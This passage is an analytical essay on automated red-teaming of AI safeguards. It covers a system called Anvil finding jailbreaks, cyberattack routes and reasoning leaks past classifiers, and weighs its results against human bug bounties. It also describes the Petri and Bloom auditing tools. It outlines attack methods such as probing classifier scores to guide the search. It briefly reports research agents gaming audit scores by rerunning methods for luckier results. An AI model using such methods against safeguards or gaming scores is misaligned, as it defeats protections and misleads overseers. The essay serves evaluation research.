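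The 8.5% success rate supports the concern that an attacker with an ordinary open model and no expertise can get some harmful replies from each of these products. About half of the successful tree searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step. Franco warns that at millions of interactions a day, success rates like these mean a steady stream of harmful output. However, the 8.5% is the success rate of an entire search on a request chosen for being harmful, so it can't be multiplied by a model's daily traffic to estimate how much harmful output it produces.

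### Anvil and the bug bounties

Anthropic's bug bounty pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the test was whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants'.

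On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) announced in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it had succeeded with an automated system, which it ran on eight questions from the bounties against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

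In November the company described a system called Anvil. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on the announcement, gives the same eight questions, three generations, 23 wins and one tie. The two announcements almost certainly describe the same experiment, so the second doesn't confirm the first.

Anvil is an adaptive search in which Claude does the planning. It starts many independent Claude sessions, each sending requests to the protected model, reading what comes back and deciding what to try next. Researchers can give it starting strategies.

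The 24 comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they involve only eight questions. A system that is good at one question has an advantage on it against all three classifiers. Neither account explains who rated the severity of the jailbreaks or on what scale. Anthropic has published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks, but neither account links the ratings to it. Anthropic set the goal, ran the test and judged the result, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) notes that the company presented no independent validation.

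### Did people and machine have equal conditions?

Human testers and Anvil faced the same questions and classifiers, but probably not under the same conditions. In one bounty, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Comparing those weeks with Anvil's two days favors Anvil because it can run many sessions at once. It is fairer to compare results for the same number of requests, and 智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average by that measure.

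Anvil seems to have had better information than the bounty participants, though. Anthropic's previous automated system had no tool for probing the classifier's scores, which implies that Anvil does. Participants probably learned only whether a request got through. A score shows which failed attempt came closest, much as code coverage does in fuzzing. If the starting strategies came from earlier bounty submissions, Anvil also built on participants' work.

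People still found more kinds of attack than Anvil. Anthropic had Claude summarise samples of people's and Anvil's attempts and sort them into 54 strategies. Both used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. Anvil scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and the six that only it used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. On these figures, Anvil was better at carrying out an attack. A developer who replaced the bounty with Anvil could still lose those 18 strategies, although many of them were weak.

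Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents searched for training methods, faced a similar problem when they compared the agents with people. They collected 30 proposals from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after submitting it. The agents tried many ideas and kept the best. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the team cautioned against reading the result as a direct comparison of human and machine ability. The same caution applies to Anvil.

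The results weaken the reassurance that earlier human testing offered. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper from January 2026, reported more than 1,700 hours of red teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The questions and classifiers may not be the ones Anvil faced, and defeating a classifier on single questions is easier than on all eight. But Anvil's quick success on related classifiers suggests that human testers can search for a long time and still miss attacks that work.

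### Cyberattacks and leaked reasoning

Anthropic also compared Anvil with outside experts on cybersecurity. The target model had to complete an attack in a simulated environment without its classifiers stopping it. The test used six tasks and four versions of the protected target, for 24 combinations. The experts tried 22 and reported success in 11. Anthropic threw out nine of those successes because the experts had used a second, less protected model to write or run some of the code. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.

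Anthropic's rule makes sense for testing whether the target's own safeguards hold. A real attacker would have no reason to follow it, so the nine successes it discarded may be better evidence of what criminals could do. Anvil led under both rules, but the size of its lead depends on which is used, since the experts succeeded in two of 22 combinations under the strict rule and 11 under the loose one.

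The safeguards slowed Anvil considerably but did not stop it. Most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages without safeguards and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them, and the cost rose by as much as 28 times. A success rate of 24 out of 24 would hide this difference, so a comparison with the safeguards switched off is more useful to a defender.

The third test concerned leaks of the hidden reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anvil found its first substantive leak after 435 requests, and human experts found theirs after about 102,200, or 235 times as many. Each count is based on a single leak. If the chance of success per request was small and constant for each method, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 6 to about 9,000. Anvil's lead is unlikely to be luck, but its size is very uncertain.

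The experts reached their first leak after a little over 27 hours, averaging about one request a second. People can't type that fast, so the experts were almost certainly running their own programs. The comparison is then between Anvil and experts using other automated tools, not experts working by hand. A more reliable result is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the number of requests the experts needed for their first leak. Anvil's worst leaks were about as serious as the experts'.

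### When Anthropic turned the search into a score

Anthropic then used Anvil to compare versions of the classifier that guards against these leaks. It built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using the library cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and produced the same ranking of versions. Strategies found while searching for unknown failures had become a repeatable test for comparing products, much as the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations had five years earlier.

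The company measured progress in three ways, which makes this the rare case where a reader can set a static test, an adaptive search and real use side by side:

| Measure | Target | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks that got past the classifier | – | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to produce a leak | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| The same | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
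| Attempts in real traffic that extracted reasoning | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. The saved attacks became almost 80 times less likely to succeed, while an attacker who could adapt had to work only three or four times as hard. On Opus 5, real attempts succeeded a little under half as often as before.

The real-traffic figures are the most valuable, since outside testers can't collect them. Anthropic acknowledges that it made other improvements over the same period, so the gains can't be attributed to Anvil alone. The 0% for Fable 5.1 would be more informative alongside the number of attempts.

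### When the attacker refuses

An attacker model with safety training may decline to attack. The Italian researchers avoided this by using attackers without such training. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the Claude model inside Anvil, they blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Anvil also did better when the Claude model behind it was more capable. An outsider repeating Anthropic's test with a publicly available Claude would therefore get a far weaker attacker, so the target would look safer.

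In a test that the security company Dreadnode published in May 2026, an AI agent planned and ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, and 85% counted as successful. The author concedes that the agent refused to run some of the tests. The 85% therefore covers only the attacks that the agent was willing to make, and an agent is most likely to refuse requests about the most serious harms. A success rate per attack can also rise because the agent repeats what has already worked, so it doesn't show how many different goals the agent achieved.

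### Petri and Bloom

The same loop can look for misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving a user, instead of harmful answers to malicious users. Anthropic has released two open-source tools for this, Petri and Bloom. Petri is closer to red teaming, with an auditor model in place of the attacker. The auditor follows a researcher's instructions about what to explore and simulates the users and tools that the target interacts with, and a judge model grades the resulting conversation. Bloom is closer to a benchmark. It generates situations that might bring out one behaviour specified by the researcher and measures how often that behaviour appears.

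In practice, Petri also produces scores. When Anthropic announced the research by Chen and colleagues, it called Petri an automated auditing tool and said that such tools "quantify" failures. That research used Petri mostly as an extra check, but in a further experiment the main result was a Petri score. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Diario TI reports that the method it chose closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

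Used like this, the audit serves as a benchmark. The seven-point difference covers only the ten kinds of failure in the audit, as Diario TI rightly warns, so it does not by itself show that a few days of automated work nearly matched Anthropic's full process. If Claude also used the audit to choose among the 50 methods, the 65% is probably too high, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Agents in the wider project had sometimes exploited such luck deliberately by rerunning a method in the hope of a better score. Reviewers found this or other cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs.

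Anthropic also draws on audits in what it publishes about each model. It says that agreement with Claude's Constitution, its statement of how the model should behave, is a "core metric" in its automated alignment assessment, and that it reports this metric for every model it assesses. Readers will therefore use the metric to rank models.

To find out whether such an assessment would catch a badly behaved model, Anthropic has tested its alignment arguments on models it deliberately trained to misbehave, which is the kind of check Kaur recommends. The company says it did less of this testing than it had intended.

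### What company reports can establish

A company is usually believable when it reports that its own classifiers failed, because it has little to gain from inventing the failure. Anthropic's claim that Anvil got dangerous information past its biological weapons classifiers therefore deserves more trust than its claim that Anvil beat the bounty participants. With the second claim, Anthropic is reporting that it met one of its own goals, and the claim depends on severity ratings that only Anthropic has seen.

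A company can sensibly withhold the attacks and still publish other details. Anthropic could release the severity scale, the number of requests each side made and the information each side received, none of which would help an attacker much. It could also have outside experts rate a sample of the jailbreaks without knowing which came from people and which from Anvil. Anthropic has promised a more detailed account of the comparison, but its own account would not replace outside ratings.

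Outside researchers have more independence than the developer but less information. The Italian researchers could choose their own requests and judges and had no product to defend, but unlike Anthropic, they couldn't see why Fable 5 returned so many empty replies or how often real users attempt such attacks.

Most testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would have more access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access. Evaluators with this access could rerun Anvil with its safeguards off and check the severity ratings against the original replies. The proposal is supposed to answer, among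 other questions, who pays the evaluators and how they stay independent.
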